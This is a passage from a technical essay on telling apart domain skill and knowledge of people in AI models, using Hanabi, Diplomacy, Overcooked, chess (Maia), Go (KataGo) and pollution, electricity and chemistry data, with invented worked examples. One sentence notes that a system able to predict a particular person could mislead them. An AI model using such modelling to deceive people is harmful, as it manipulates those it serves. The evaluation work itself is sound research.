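The self-play bot in this experiment was unusually compatible with other runs of its own training method. It scored 20.99 with runs that differed only in their random starting point, but only 9.15 with people. Agents trained by the same method can share habits that nobody else has, so pairing them is a weak test of how well they play with strangers. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports a self-play agent that does as well with separate runs of its own method as with itself. The paper also tests that agent with partners trained by other methods,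 which is a stricter check.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and write their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they can't talk. A player often needs another player's unit to support an attack, and the support order has to match the attack exactly, so players depend on shared expectations about who will do what.

A player's score is the square of the number of supply centres it holds, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The seven scores add up to 100%, so an agent playing six copies of itself averages 14.3% however good it is. That average is the baseline for its score among people.

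In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. In a two-player version, DORA took 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players (78% after a correction for luck). In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

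The following year, many of the same researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. The strongest agents, two versions of Diplodocus, chose moves in self-play to maximise

expected score − λ × D

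where D measures how far the agent's choices stray from a model of human play. A large λ keeps the agent close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue points. When Diplodocus planned a turn, it assumed that the players had a range of λ values, from fairly human-like to almost purely score-seeking, and then played its own move with a small one. It could therefore expect human-like moves from others and still make stronger moves itself.

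| Agent | Use of human games | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | stays near human play in training | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with a weaker pull | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | learns the best reply to an imitation model | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | none | 13% ± 3% |

The gap between DORA and the others is the best evidence from the three games that human data helps an agent play with humans. The differences among the top three are too small to be conclusive. DORA also became worse at predicting human moves as it trained, but that is a different measure with its own difficulties.

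DORA's low score is still weak evidence about human conventions in particular, because DORA seems to fit in badly with any group that plays differently from its own. The researchers trained a second DORA from a different random start and placed one agent among six copies of the other. The lone DORA scored 7.5% in one arrangement and 3.2% in the other, which is worse than DORA did among people. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because six copies of a strong agent that share one set of conventions are harder to play with than six people who may not.

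### Good scores without human data

Two years after the first Overcooked study, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that training with varied partners can be enough for an agent to play well with people. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starts and saved each at three stages: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these frozen partners. It learned to cope with different conventions by playing with agents from different starts, and with weak players by playing with agents saved at the early stages.

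In a study with 114 people, this agent delivered more soup with human partners than agents trained by self-play, in a shared population, or with an imitation model of people, and participants preferred it. Training with weak partners mattered most. Without them, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human stand-in and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people often stand still, which poorly trained partners also do a lot but well-trained copies rarely do.

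The agent even used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, although it had never seen a person play. So neither a high score with people nor human-like behaviour shows that an agent has learned about humans. Human data may still be useful, since the imitation models learned from only a few games per kitchen. But the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely now seems to explain much of what they found, at least in Overcooked.

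*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Its agent learned to handle a deliberately diverse set of conventions. In a study with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of a team with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen. The evidence is modest because the result comes from one kitchen, with p = 0.045.

Varying the self-play partners has limits, because they all pursue the game's reward. A person might dislike onions and make only tomato soup, even when onion soup earns more reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignoring such a partner and adding onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Partners with human tastes that the rules don't reward are therefore a better test of human knowledge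 than partners who only play well. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) tries to measure what human data adds to variety. It models partners from simulated agents, from human games, or from both, and sets up a study in which people play with nine agents.

### Yōkai and partners' beliefs

An agent's score with unfamiliar partners doesn't show whether it adapts by tracking their beliefs or by some simpler habit. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) presents a cooperative game in which beliefs matter more. Players sort nine face-down cards into three colour groups. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. A player can end the game early for a higher score, but doing so safely requires inferring the colours of unseen cards from the partner's actions.

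Five people won 95% of their 25 games, and in 65% they ended the game early and still won. The best agent, which had a perfect record of every card it had looked at, won 72% of games with a copy of itself and never won by ending early. With an agent from a separate run, it won about 9%. Other-play with shuffled colours and a rotated table nearly closed this gap, with 33% for a copy and 27% for an agent from a separate run, but mainly by making the agent worse with its copy. A small gap can mean that an agent is mediocre with everyone, so a tester should report both scores as well as the difference.

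The researchers also tested belief directly. A partner has moved a card the agent has not seen next to one the agent knows is blue. An agent that relies only on the cards it has looked at sees two equally good moves, joining a pair of blue cards or a pair of red ones. An agent that understands the partner's move infers that the unseen card is also blue, so joining the blue cards completes a group. The agent that played best with strangers ranked this move about 87th among its options on average, while it ranked mistaken moves, such as joining cards of different colours, about 30th, so its improved score with strangers had not come from reading their intentions. The strangers were also agents, so these results concern knowledge of agents in general and not of humans.

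### Comparing three kinds of partner

A tester can narrow down what a score means by pairing the same frozen agent with three kinds of partner: copies of itself, unfamiliar non-human agents, and human-like partners who are as skilled as the non-human ones. The loss between copies and unfamiliar agents shows how badly the agent adapts to strangers in general. Only the difference between the last two scores is evidence about humans in particular:

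human margin = score with human-like partners − score with equally skilled non-human partners

The table gives made-up scores, in soups per game.

| Agent's training partners | Copies | Non-human strangers | Human-like partners | Human margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Varied artificial agents | 18 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Models of human players | 17 | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Artificial agents that all walk clockwise | 18 | 15 | 9 | −6 |

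The self-play agent's score drops by 14 soups when it plays with people, but it drops by the same amount with any stranger. The agent trained with varied partners scores highest with people but shows no sign of knowing anything about them. The agent trained with models of human players scores one soup less with people and does show such knowledge. The simple test assumed that a drop with people means the agent lacks a human convention, which is true only in the last row.

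The hard part is matching the artificial partners' skill to people's. The tester can save agents at several stages of training, as Strouse and colleagues did, and choose those that score as well when paired with copies of themselves as pairs of people do. The agents should come from several training methods, because agents from one method may share habits. A control agent trained without human data should play with the same partners. If it also does better with the human-like ones, those partners are easier to work with, and the tester should subtract the control's margin from the tested model's.

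Both real people and an imitation model are worth using, since people adapt and the model doesn't. Real people need a warm-up game. In the Overcooked study in *CooT* (2025), participants play one before they play with seven agents in each of three kitchens. The tester should record scores rather than rely on what people say about their partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a human-AI team's score in Hanabi only weakly predicted how much the person liked the AI.

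Hanabi researchers already run something close to this comparison. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) tests agents with copies of themselves, with agents from separate training runs, and with a "clone bot" that imitates human players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports scores with all three kinds of partner for the three-player game. Its training method uses no conventions at its first level.

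| Method | Copies | Separate runs | Clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

The off-belief agent loses almost nothing when paired with agents trained the same way in separate runs, but it loses 7.3 points with the clone. The agent doesn't use human conventions, which could explain the loss. But the clone imitates people and is probably a weaker player than the trained agents, which would also lower the score. Researchers could measure how much of the loss is due to the clone's conventions by pairing the agent with weakened versions of the agents from separate runs, chosen to score as well with each other as the clone does with copies of itself.

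## Predicting human moves in chess and Go

Old game records are useful for testing because the recorded players, unlike human partners, can't adapt to an agent's habits. The tester shows the model positions that people faced and measures how much probability it gives to the move each person chose.

People often play good moves, so a predictor can anticipate many of them using knowledge of the game alone. A model's knowledge of players is therefore measured by how much it outperforms such a predictor, which serves as the domain baseline.

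### Three predictors and one position

Suppose people in a certain position play the best move, A, 50% of the time. They play B, a natural-looking mistake, 40% of the time, and C, an equally bad but odd-looking one, 10% of the time. A model that knows only the game can see that A is best and that B and C are equally bad, so it gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. Its log loss is its surprise at each move, weighted by how often people play that move:

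0.5 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.82 bits

This model is too confident that people will find the best move. The tester can flatten its probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1:

q(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

With T = 3, this turns 80/10/10 into 50/25/25 and reduces the loss to 1.50 bits. A third predictor, which reflects how people play, predicts 50/40/10 and has a loss of 1.36 bits.

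| Predictor | A | B | C | Log loss | Top-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the game only | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.82 bits | 50% |
| Knows the game only, flattened | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 bits | 50% |
| Knows the game and people | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.36 bits | 50% |

Flattening saves 0.32 bits because the tester chose T to fit how often people make mistakes, so the model should get no credit for that improvement. Only the remaining 0.14 bits come from knowing which mistakes people make. A tester who skipped the flattening would credit the third predictor with 0.46 bits, more than three times the correct amount. The tester should choose T on one set of positions and score on another, and should flatten the tested model in the same way as the baseline.

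The third predictor's probabilities match what people do, so no other predictor can beat 1.36 bits here. The margin is therefore small, so a test needs many positions to detect it.

Top-move accuracy is 50% for all three predictors, because each gives A the highest probability. Most published work on human-like chess still reports accuracy, which *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises for missing the natural variability of human decisions. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) also reports perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the log loss in bits. Perplexity is the number of equally likely moves that would be as hard to predict, and it is about 3.5, 2.8 and 2.6 for the three predictors.

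Accuracy does have one advantage. Flattening never changes a model's first choice, so a difference in accuracy can't come from overconfidence.

### The human-trained network and AlphaGo Zero

In the 2017 comparison described in the opening section, a network trained on games from KGS, an online Go server, predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero needed less than 24 hours of training to beat the Go program built on that network. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, may have learned a different kind of strategy from the ones humans use.

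The human-trained network was trained on amateur games but tested on professional ones, so its margin over AlphaGo Zero may understate how well it could predict amateurs' moves.

It also did better at predicting who would win the professional games. Any model that estimates the chance of winning can be given this second test, which probably draws on some of the same knowledge as predicting moves. Whether a person wins from a given position depends on whether both players find the right moves later on, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned its estimates from games against itself.

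A low score at predicting human moves is only weak evidence that an agent trained to win has learned little about people, because its output favours strong moves regardless of what it has learned.

A tester could look for hidden knowledge by freezing the agent and training a small addition to it on human games. *UniMaia* (2026) does something similar for another purpose. It uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, and trains added parts that steer it toward human-like play while leaving its original network unchanged. But the added parts learn from human games, so their success could come entirely from that training. A tester would have to attach the same parts to a control model and check whether they do as well there.

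### Maia and ordinary chess engines

The most thorough comparison between a human-trained model and engines comes from chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks based on AlphaZero's design and trained on games from Lichess, a free website where people had by then played over a billion games. Lichess players have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose, and the average at the time was 1525. Each Maia network learned from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900.

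Unlike AlphaZero, Maia learns to predict the move that a person played instead of the best move, and it does so without searching ahead. Adding even a short search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because search finds moves that people overlook. Giving it the previous six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

For the test, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions, from each rating band. They compared Maia with versions of Leela from different stages of its training and with Stockfish, a traditional engine that they weakened by limiting its depth, the number of moves ahead it could search. The table shows the rating band in which each model did best.

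| Model | Best accuracy | Rating of the players in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, late version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the version that searched deepest was among the best predictors even of weak players. Making an engine play worse therefore doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Leela's accuracy hardly depended on the players' ratings, and one intermediate version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated close to those it had trained on.

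In predicting the moves of 1900-rated players, the best Maia network beats the deepest Stockfish by 11.8 points and the best Leela by 6.9. A tester who used only Stockfish as a baseline would count almost 5 points of chess knowledge as knowledge of people. It is safer to try many engines at many strengths and keep the one that predicts people best.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also sorted the moves by how much each reduced the player's chance of winning. All the models predicted good moves better than bad ones, but the Maia networks almost always predicted moves more accurately than every version of Leela, even when the moves were large errors. Predicting errors is close to the last step of the invented example, where the model has to predict which mistake a person will make.

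Any two of the Maia networks chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, more often than any of them agreed with an engine. Most of what they learned therefore seems to be common to players of all levels, with a smaller part specific to skill.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained another network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning chances in one move. Half the test positions led to a blunder, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% when it also received information such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation. Some of this accuracy could come from knowledge of chess rather than of people, since a position with only one good move is hard for anyone. A baseline using only chess knowledge might count how many of the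 available moves are blunders.

### Maia's successors

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games, that takes both players' ratings as input along with the position. This allows *Playing Dumb* (2026) to keep the position and the network fixed and change only the rating, from below 1100 to at least 2000 in 11 steps. Any change in the predicted move must then come from what the model learned about how skill affects play.

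*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. A tester could score these predictions too, and might learn more about people from them than from the moves, because the rules of chess don't determine when a player should resign.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) presented Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human chess moves. The table gives accuracies on 884,049 positions from Lichess games played in 2022. In the table, "Maia" means whichever of the original nine networks was closest to the player's rating.

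| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 79 million |

This comparison includes no engine, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 51.6% to 57.1% comes from knowledge of people. Some of it may come from better chess. Monroe and colleagues used the same architecture to strengthen Leela by over 100 rating points, so the design helps with playing chess as well as predicting human moves. A tester who adopts a newer human model should also update the baseline.

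GPT-3.5, a general language model, did better than Maia-2. One reason may be that it received the earlier moves of the game, while Maia-2 received only the current position. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3's accuracy rose substantially when they added the seven previous positions to its input, and that going back further made no significant difference.

This gain from history can serve as a test of whether a model knows about people. In chess, the best move depends on the current position and a few details such as castling rights and repetitions, so a perfect player wouldn't need the rest of the game's history. But a person's earlier moves reveal their plans and weaknesses, so if history improves a model's predictions, the model is probably using information about the player. Earlier positions might instead make the current one easier for an imperfect network to process, for instance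 by showing which piece has just moved. To check, the tester can train a network of the same design to predict an engine's moves. If history improves those predictions as much, the gain isn't specific to people.

Other models predict individual players. According to *Matilda*, further training Maia on one person's games adds 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy, but this takes at least 5,000 games, and around 1,000 doesn't help. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from the most similar players in a reference group and needs only about 20 games. For safety, predicting individuals is more worrying than predicting how 1500-rated players behave on average, because a system has to predict a particular person to mislead them.

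### KataGo's human-style network

Go has a similar model, a network released in July 2024 for KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, the network learned from a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of every rank, and it can also predict professional play in a particular historical year. The page suggests using it to estimate a player's rank, or to help a teaching program pick out mistakes that a slightly stronger player would have avoided.

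A tester can use the human-style network as a positive control and KataGo's normal network as a domain baseline. If a set of Go positions doesn't distinguish the two networks, it won't show whether another model knows about people.

The year setting reveals a problem with the baseline. A developer's post in the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x* describes how an early version of the network changes its predictions with the date. Professionals' use of the 3-3 invasion, a stone placed deep in the opponent's corner, changes sharply across 2017 and 2018. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero appeared in those years, and at one stage of its training, AlphaGo Zero played the 3-3 invasion more often than any other corner sequence.

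Professionals probably copied the programs' openings. A self-play network would then predict professionals' openings better after 2018 than before, even though it had learned nothing about the players. Agreement between a model and recent human players may therefore mean that the players learned from a machine, so a tester should compare results on games from before and after strong programs became available.

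### A chess-only model that learned to estimate skill

Maia-2 and its successors receive players' ratings as input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model without ratings and found that it still learned to estimate players' skill.

The model has the same design as a language model, but its only training data was 16 million Lichess games. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the model had to predict the next character. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board. The larger of two versions, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which plays at a rating of roughly 1300.

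Karvonen then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal values between turns 25 and 35 to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time. Probes on a control model with the same architecture but random weights were right 69.3% of the time. That is the right baseline, rather than 50%, because even random processing preserves some features of a game that correlate with skill.

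A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen also tested the effect of changing the model's internal values. Karvonen subtracted the average internal values in 2,000 low-skill games from those in 2,000 high-skill games and called the result a skill vector. Adding this vector to the internal values raised the model's score against Stockfish slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%.

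The effect was larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where adding the skill vector raised the model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that the model treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and predicted more bad moves. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

This is the clearest case in these games of a domain-restricted model learning about people from records of what they did. The model's task was to predict the next character, and estimating skill helped because the next moves depend on who is playing. But what it learned may be modest. The rule "the moves so far have been bad, so expect more bad moves" describes how humans behave in one domain, and it would produce all of these results without any notion of a person with beliefs or intentions.

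A tester could look for the same ability without examining the model's internal values, in any model that takes the earlier moves as input. The tester would find pairs of games that reach the same position, one through careful moves and the other through an exchange of blunders. The best next move is the same in both. If the model gives a natural mistake a probability of 0.2 after the careful game and 0.45 after the clumsy one, it has inferred something about the players. The tester can then check whether people do make that mistake more often after clumsy games.

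### Which positions to use

Easy positions are a poor test of whether a model can predict human moves. When one player captures a piece and the other can simply recapture, people and engines mostly agree, so the model and the baseline get about the same score. Positions where people often make mistakes are more informative.

Testing only on positions where the person made a mistake rewards a model that expects mistakes everywhere. In the invented example, a pessimistic model that gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45% has a log loss of 2.24 bits over all moves, far worse than the 1.36 bits of the predictor that matches people's choices. Among the mistakes alone, B makes up 80% and C 20%, and the pessimistic model scores better, with a log loss of 1.15 bits against 1.72.

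The tester can fix this by selecting positions before looking at the move played, for example by how many tempting errors an engine finds in them. The tester can also score only the choice among mistakes, by removing A and rescaling the other probabilities. The predictor that captures human errors then assigns 80/20 and loses 0.72 bits, while the pessimistic model and the flattened baseline both assign 50/50 and lose 1 bit.

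Researchers usually discard hurried moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ignored the fastest types of game and every move made with less than 30 seconds left, and the 2022 test set used for Maia-3 applies a similar limit. People make more mistakes when they hurry, so a test that drops these moves loses some information about people. This loss matters only if the model takes the remaining time as input, in which case the tester should score hurried moves separately. For other models, hurried moves just add noise.

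Openings are also worth scoring separately. The 2022 test set leaves out the first 10 moves of each game because a model can easily memorise them, but human fashion is most visible in openings, as the 3-3 invasion shows.

Knowledge of people adds less to predictions of strong players' moves, because those players agree with engines more often. Above a rating of 1900, the best engines began to compete with some of the Maia networks. Most Lichess games come from the middle of the rating range, so a random sample would reveal little about beginners or experts. The tester should take equal numbers of games from each rating band. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used only games between players with similar ratings. *Maia-2* added a test set with mixed ratings, which could show whether a model predicts different moves when a person faces a much stronger opponent.

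### Test games that the model has already seen

A model that saw the test games in training can repeat the moves from memory, and its score will then overstate what it knows about people. Developers usually guard against this by training and testing on games from different periods. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained Maia on games up to November 2019 and tested it on games from December. *UniMaia* trained on games from 2013 to 2022 and held back those from 2023. Monroe and colleagues trained on games from January 2023 to July 2025 and tested on games from 2022.

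Each split keeps test games out of the training data only for the model it was made for. If a tester used Maia-3's 2022 positions to score UniMaia, UniMaia might have trained on some of those games. GPT-3.5's training data isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 2022 games it includes.

Excluding the test games from training doesn't remove all repetition, since many games share their first moves. Karvonen checked for this in a sample of 100 games that the model played, and by the tenth turn, none of them matched a game in the training set. This check needs the training data, which testers often won't have. With a frozen model from another developer, they can test it on games that people played after its release. These are easy to find, because Lichess publishes its games and people were already playing over a million a day there in 2020.

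## Predicting human activity from scientific and numerical data

The data behind scientific models often depends on what people did, even though the models don't predict anyone's moves. For example, traffic adds nitrogen dioxide to city air, and a database of molecules contains only those that chemists decided to make. To test such a model, one picks a quantity that it already predicts and that depends partly on human activity. The domain baseline is harder to build than in chess, because someone has to work out what the data would look like without human influence.

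### The seven-day week in polluted air

The week is a useful marker of human activity because people invented it, and hardly any natural process repeats every seven days. *Weekly cycle of NO2 by GOME measurements* (Beirle, Platt and colleagues, 2003) treats a weekly cycle in nitrogen dioxide as a signature of human sources. Burning fossil fuels produces about half of all nitrogen oxides, and industrialised countries burn less at weekends. The daily cycle is a worse marker because, although rush hours shape it, as *A data-driven supervised machine learning approach to estimating global ambient air pollution* points out, sunlight also breaks down nitrogen dioxide, so a model could predict it from the sun alone.

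The weekly cycle is stronger in some places than in others. BIRA-IASB's *Satellites reveal changes in the NO2 weekly cycle over cities* found a significant cycle in only 115 of 274 cities, and found that it has weakened in Europe and the United States. *Global near-real-time daily emissions of atmospheric pollutants from power plants* (2026) found that US power plant emissions were 5.92% below average on Sundays and 6.75% below on Mondays, while the cycle in China and India was much weaker. A tester can check whether a model predicts the cycle in places where it is clear, and whether it wrongly predicts the same cycle elsewhere.

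Aurora, a weather model built at Microsoft Research, is a good candidate for this test. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, first trained it on weather and climate data and then adapted it to forecast air pollution. It uses maps of the atmosphere at two times 12 hours apart to predict the map 12 hours later. Unlike CAMS, the European forecasting system they compared it with, Aurora has no emissions data that vary with time and place. To help it with "human behaviour", the researchers gave it the time of day, the day of the week and the day of the year, along with fixed maps of average human emissions in 2019.

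Aurora matched or beat CAMS on 74% of targets, but this is weak evidence about its knowledge of people, because wind and chemistry account for much of a pollution forecast. Bodnar and colleagues also treated CAMS's own analysis as the truth, and some of the weekly pattern in that analysis may come from the emissions data that people put into CAMS. *AIFS-COMPO* (2026), which describes a later system that also trained on CAMS data, avoids this problem by checking forecasts against independent observations.

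A more direct test uses the way Aurora forecasts nitrogen dioxide, which is to start from the level 24 hours earlier and apply a learned adjustment. A Saturday forecast starts from Friday's level, and a Monday forecast from Sunday's. A model that didn't account for the day of the week would tend to predict too much pollution on Saturdays and too little on Mondays. Aurora's input covers only the past 24 hours, so it can't copy the previous Saturday's level, and any correction for Saturdays has to come from its training.

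The tester can therefore run the same weekday maps twice, changing only the date, so that the forecast is for a Tuesday in one run and a Saturday in the other:

weekend effect = 1 − forecast(Saturday) / forecast(Tuesday)

If a city's predicted nitrogen dioxide falls from 40 units to 32, the effect is 20%, and the tester compares this with the measured drop for that city. Over the middle of an ocean, the effect should be close to zero. Ozone provides another check. According to *SOCAIRE* (2020), its daily cycle in Madrid is almost the reverse of the other pollutants', and its weekly cycle behaves similarly, so a model that lowers every pollutant at weekends would get ozone wrong.

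In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) used experiments of this form to test how well Aurora reproduces atmospheric chemistry. They added nitrogen oxides to its starting maps and compared the resulting five-day forecasts with those from the unaltered maps. Aurora captured the basic response of ozone but also predicted chemically inconsistent mixtures. Its internal representations were organised mostly around weather, and its forecasts let wildfire plumes fade towards background levels. Aurora may therefore represent sources of pollution only weakly, but traffic differs from wildfires, and its weekend effect could still be large.

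Even a large weekend effect would be weak evidence that the model reasons about minds, because it only needs to learn that pollution falls when the day-of-week input takes certain values.

### Holidays in electricity and traffic series

Some forecasting models take a series of numbers, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or the number of cars on a road, and predict how it continues. A tester should compare them with a seasonal baseline, which repeats the value from the same hour a week earlier. This baseline already captures the ordinary weekend, so reproducing that pattern shouldn't count in a model's favor. Holidays are more informative because they break the weekly pattern. For example, electricity demand on a Wednesday holiday may be closer to a Sunday's than to an ordinary Wednesday's.

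| Wednesday | Actual demand | Seasonal baseline | Model that anticipates holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Holiday | 78 | 100 | 76 |
| A week after the holiday | 100 | 78 | 100 |

The baseline is off by 22 on the holiday and again a week later, when it copies the holiday's demand. A model can avoid the second error by averaging over several weeks, so the test should score only the holiday. The forecast should also start the evening before. Otherwise, the model can extrapolate from the missing rise in demand at seven in the morning. A temperature-based forecast would be a useful second baseline, because hot weather raises demand for cooling and could hide the drop.

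A model's score depends on what its developers supplied. *Comparing quantile regression methods for probabilistic forecasting of NO2 pollution levels* describes models that receive labels for bank holidays, school holidays and days of heavy traffic, such as the return from a holiday. With these labels, a model only has to learn that certain days differ from others. Holidays that move, such as Easter, are a harder test for a model without labels, because it could learn a fixed holiday from the same date in earlier years.

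To test whether a frozen model has learned the pattern of the working week, the tester can give it electricity demand for an ordinary Monday to Friday, without dates, and have it predict the sixth day. Nothing in the five days points to a weekend, so a model that relies only on those numbers will predict another working day. A model that has learned from many series produced by human activity may predict a drop. River levels can serve as a control, because they should not fall on the sixth day.

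A related check is to stretch the weekly cycle in the data to eight days and compare how much history the model needs before it predicts each version. If it needs less for the seven-day cycle, it has learned that seven-day cycles are common, which is a fact about people. If it needs the same amount for both, it is probably just good at finding cycles.

Some forecasting models get even the difference between weekdays and weekends wrong. *Predictive Modelling of Solid Waste Generation through Time Series Analysis* (2026) compared four models trained on a municipality's waste data from 2012 to 2017, with weekdays and weekends kept separate, and used them to forecast 2018. Only SARIMAX, a statistical model, correctly predicted more waste on weekdays. The other three, including two recurrent neural networks, predicted more at weekends. SARIMAX did better because its designers had written a weekly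 cycle into its equations, so its success reflects their knowledge of people.

### The molecules that chemists choose

Chemical data also reflects people's choices about what to study. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) examined 5,010 published crystal structures of metal oxides that chemists had grown around amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. The 70 most common of the 415 amines appeared in 79% of the structures.

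The researchers found no evidence that popular amines form crystals more easily. They chose 55 amines sold at similar prices, 27 of them popular and 28 rare or absent from the published structures, and ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen acidity and quantities. At least one good crystal formed with 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%), a difference that could easily be chance. Having also ruled out cost and availability, they attributed the skew to human influence but did not identify a psychological cause.

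These experiments provide a measured domain baseline, which most fields lack. They give no chemical reason to expect the popular amines to appear more often, so a predictor based only on chemistry should assign equal probability to all 415, for a log loss of log₂(415), or 8.7 bits, per published amine. A predictor that also uses the list of 70 popular amines, and gives them 79% of the probability, has a log loss of about 7.4 bits. A model that generates such crystals could be scored on the same scale, and a gain of 1.3 bits or more over the chemistry-only predictor would show that it had learned chemists' preferences. The estimate is rough because the experiments covered only 55 amines, and some of the rest may be rare because they are hard to buy.

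A tester can't tell from popularity alone whether a choice reflects habit. Jia and colleagues mention polyethylene glycol, an additive used to crystallise proteins, which appears in 36% of entries in the main database of protein structures. It also works 59% of the time, so its popularity need not reflect habit. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* calls chemists' preference for familiar choices a rational strategy.

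Jia and colleagues also showed how these habits affect a model. They trained one model on 467 reactions from laboratory notebooks, where chemists had nearly always worked at the same acidity, and another on 370 random reactions. On 110 new experiments, the first was right 69% of the time and the second 79%. Since 69 of the 110 experiments failed, always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The two models disagreed on 23 experiments, and the first model predicted failure every time. Its predictions reflected the chemists' caution because their habits had left a gap in its training data, which hardly amounts to knowledge of chemists.

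### Recognising a chemist from a molecule

Models can also learn to link molecules to individual chemists. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) used ChEMBL, a public database of how molecules act on proteins, to train a classifier that names the author of the paper in which a molecule appeared. Given only a list of the molecule's structural features, it chose among 1,815 prolific authors. The researchers put molecules with the same core structure either all in training or all in testing, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising near-copies.

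The classifier's first choice was right 27% of the time, and its first five choices included a right answer 60% of the time. Five guesses based only on how many molecules each author had would include a right answer 0.15% of the time. The classifier also lowered the log loss from 10.9 bits to 5.3, assuming the published figures use natural logarithms, as they appear to.

This shows that molecules carry information about who made them, but the classifier learned from author names, which an ordinary chemistry model is not given. Blevins and Quigley therefore tested whether the information helps with the ordinary task of predicting whether a molecule is active against a protein. They trained models on different inputs and scored each by the probability that it ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Guessing would score 0.5.

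| Input, besides the protein's identity | Score |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Probabilities for the 1,815 authors | 0.652 |
| Structural features | 0.656 |
| Author probabilities and structural features | 0.658 |

The last three scores are indistinguishable, since each varied by about 0.065 between random splits of the data. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can predict activity largely by inferring a chemist's goals and favourite targets.

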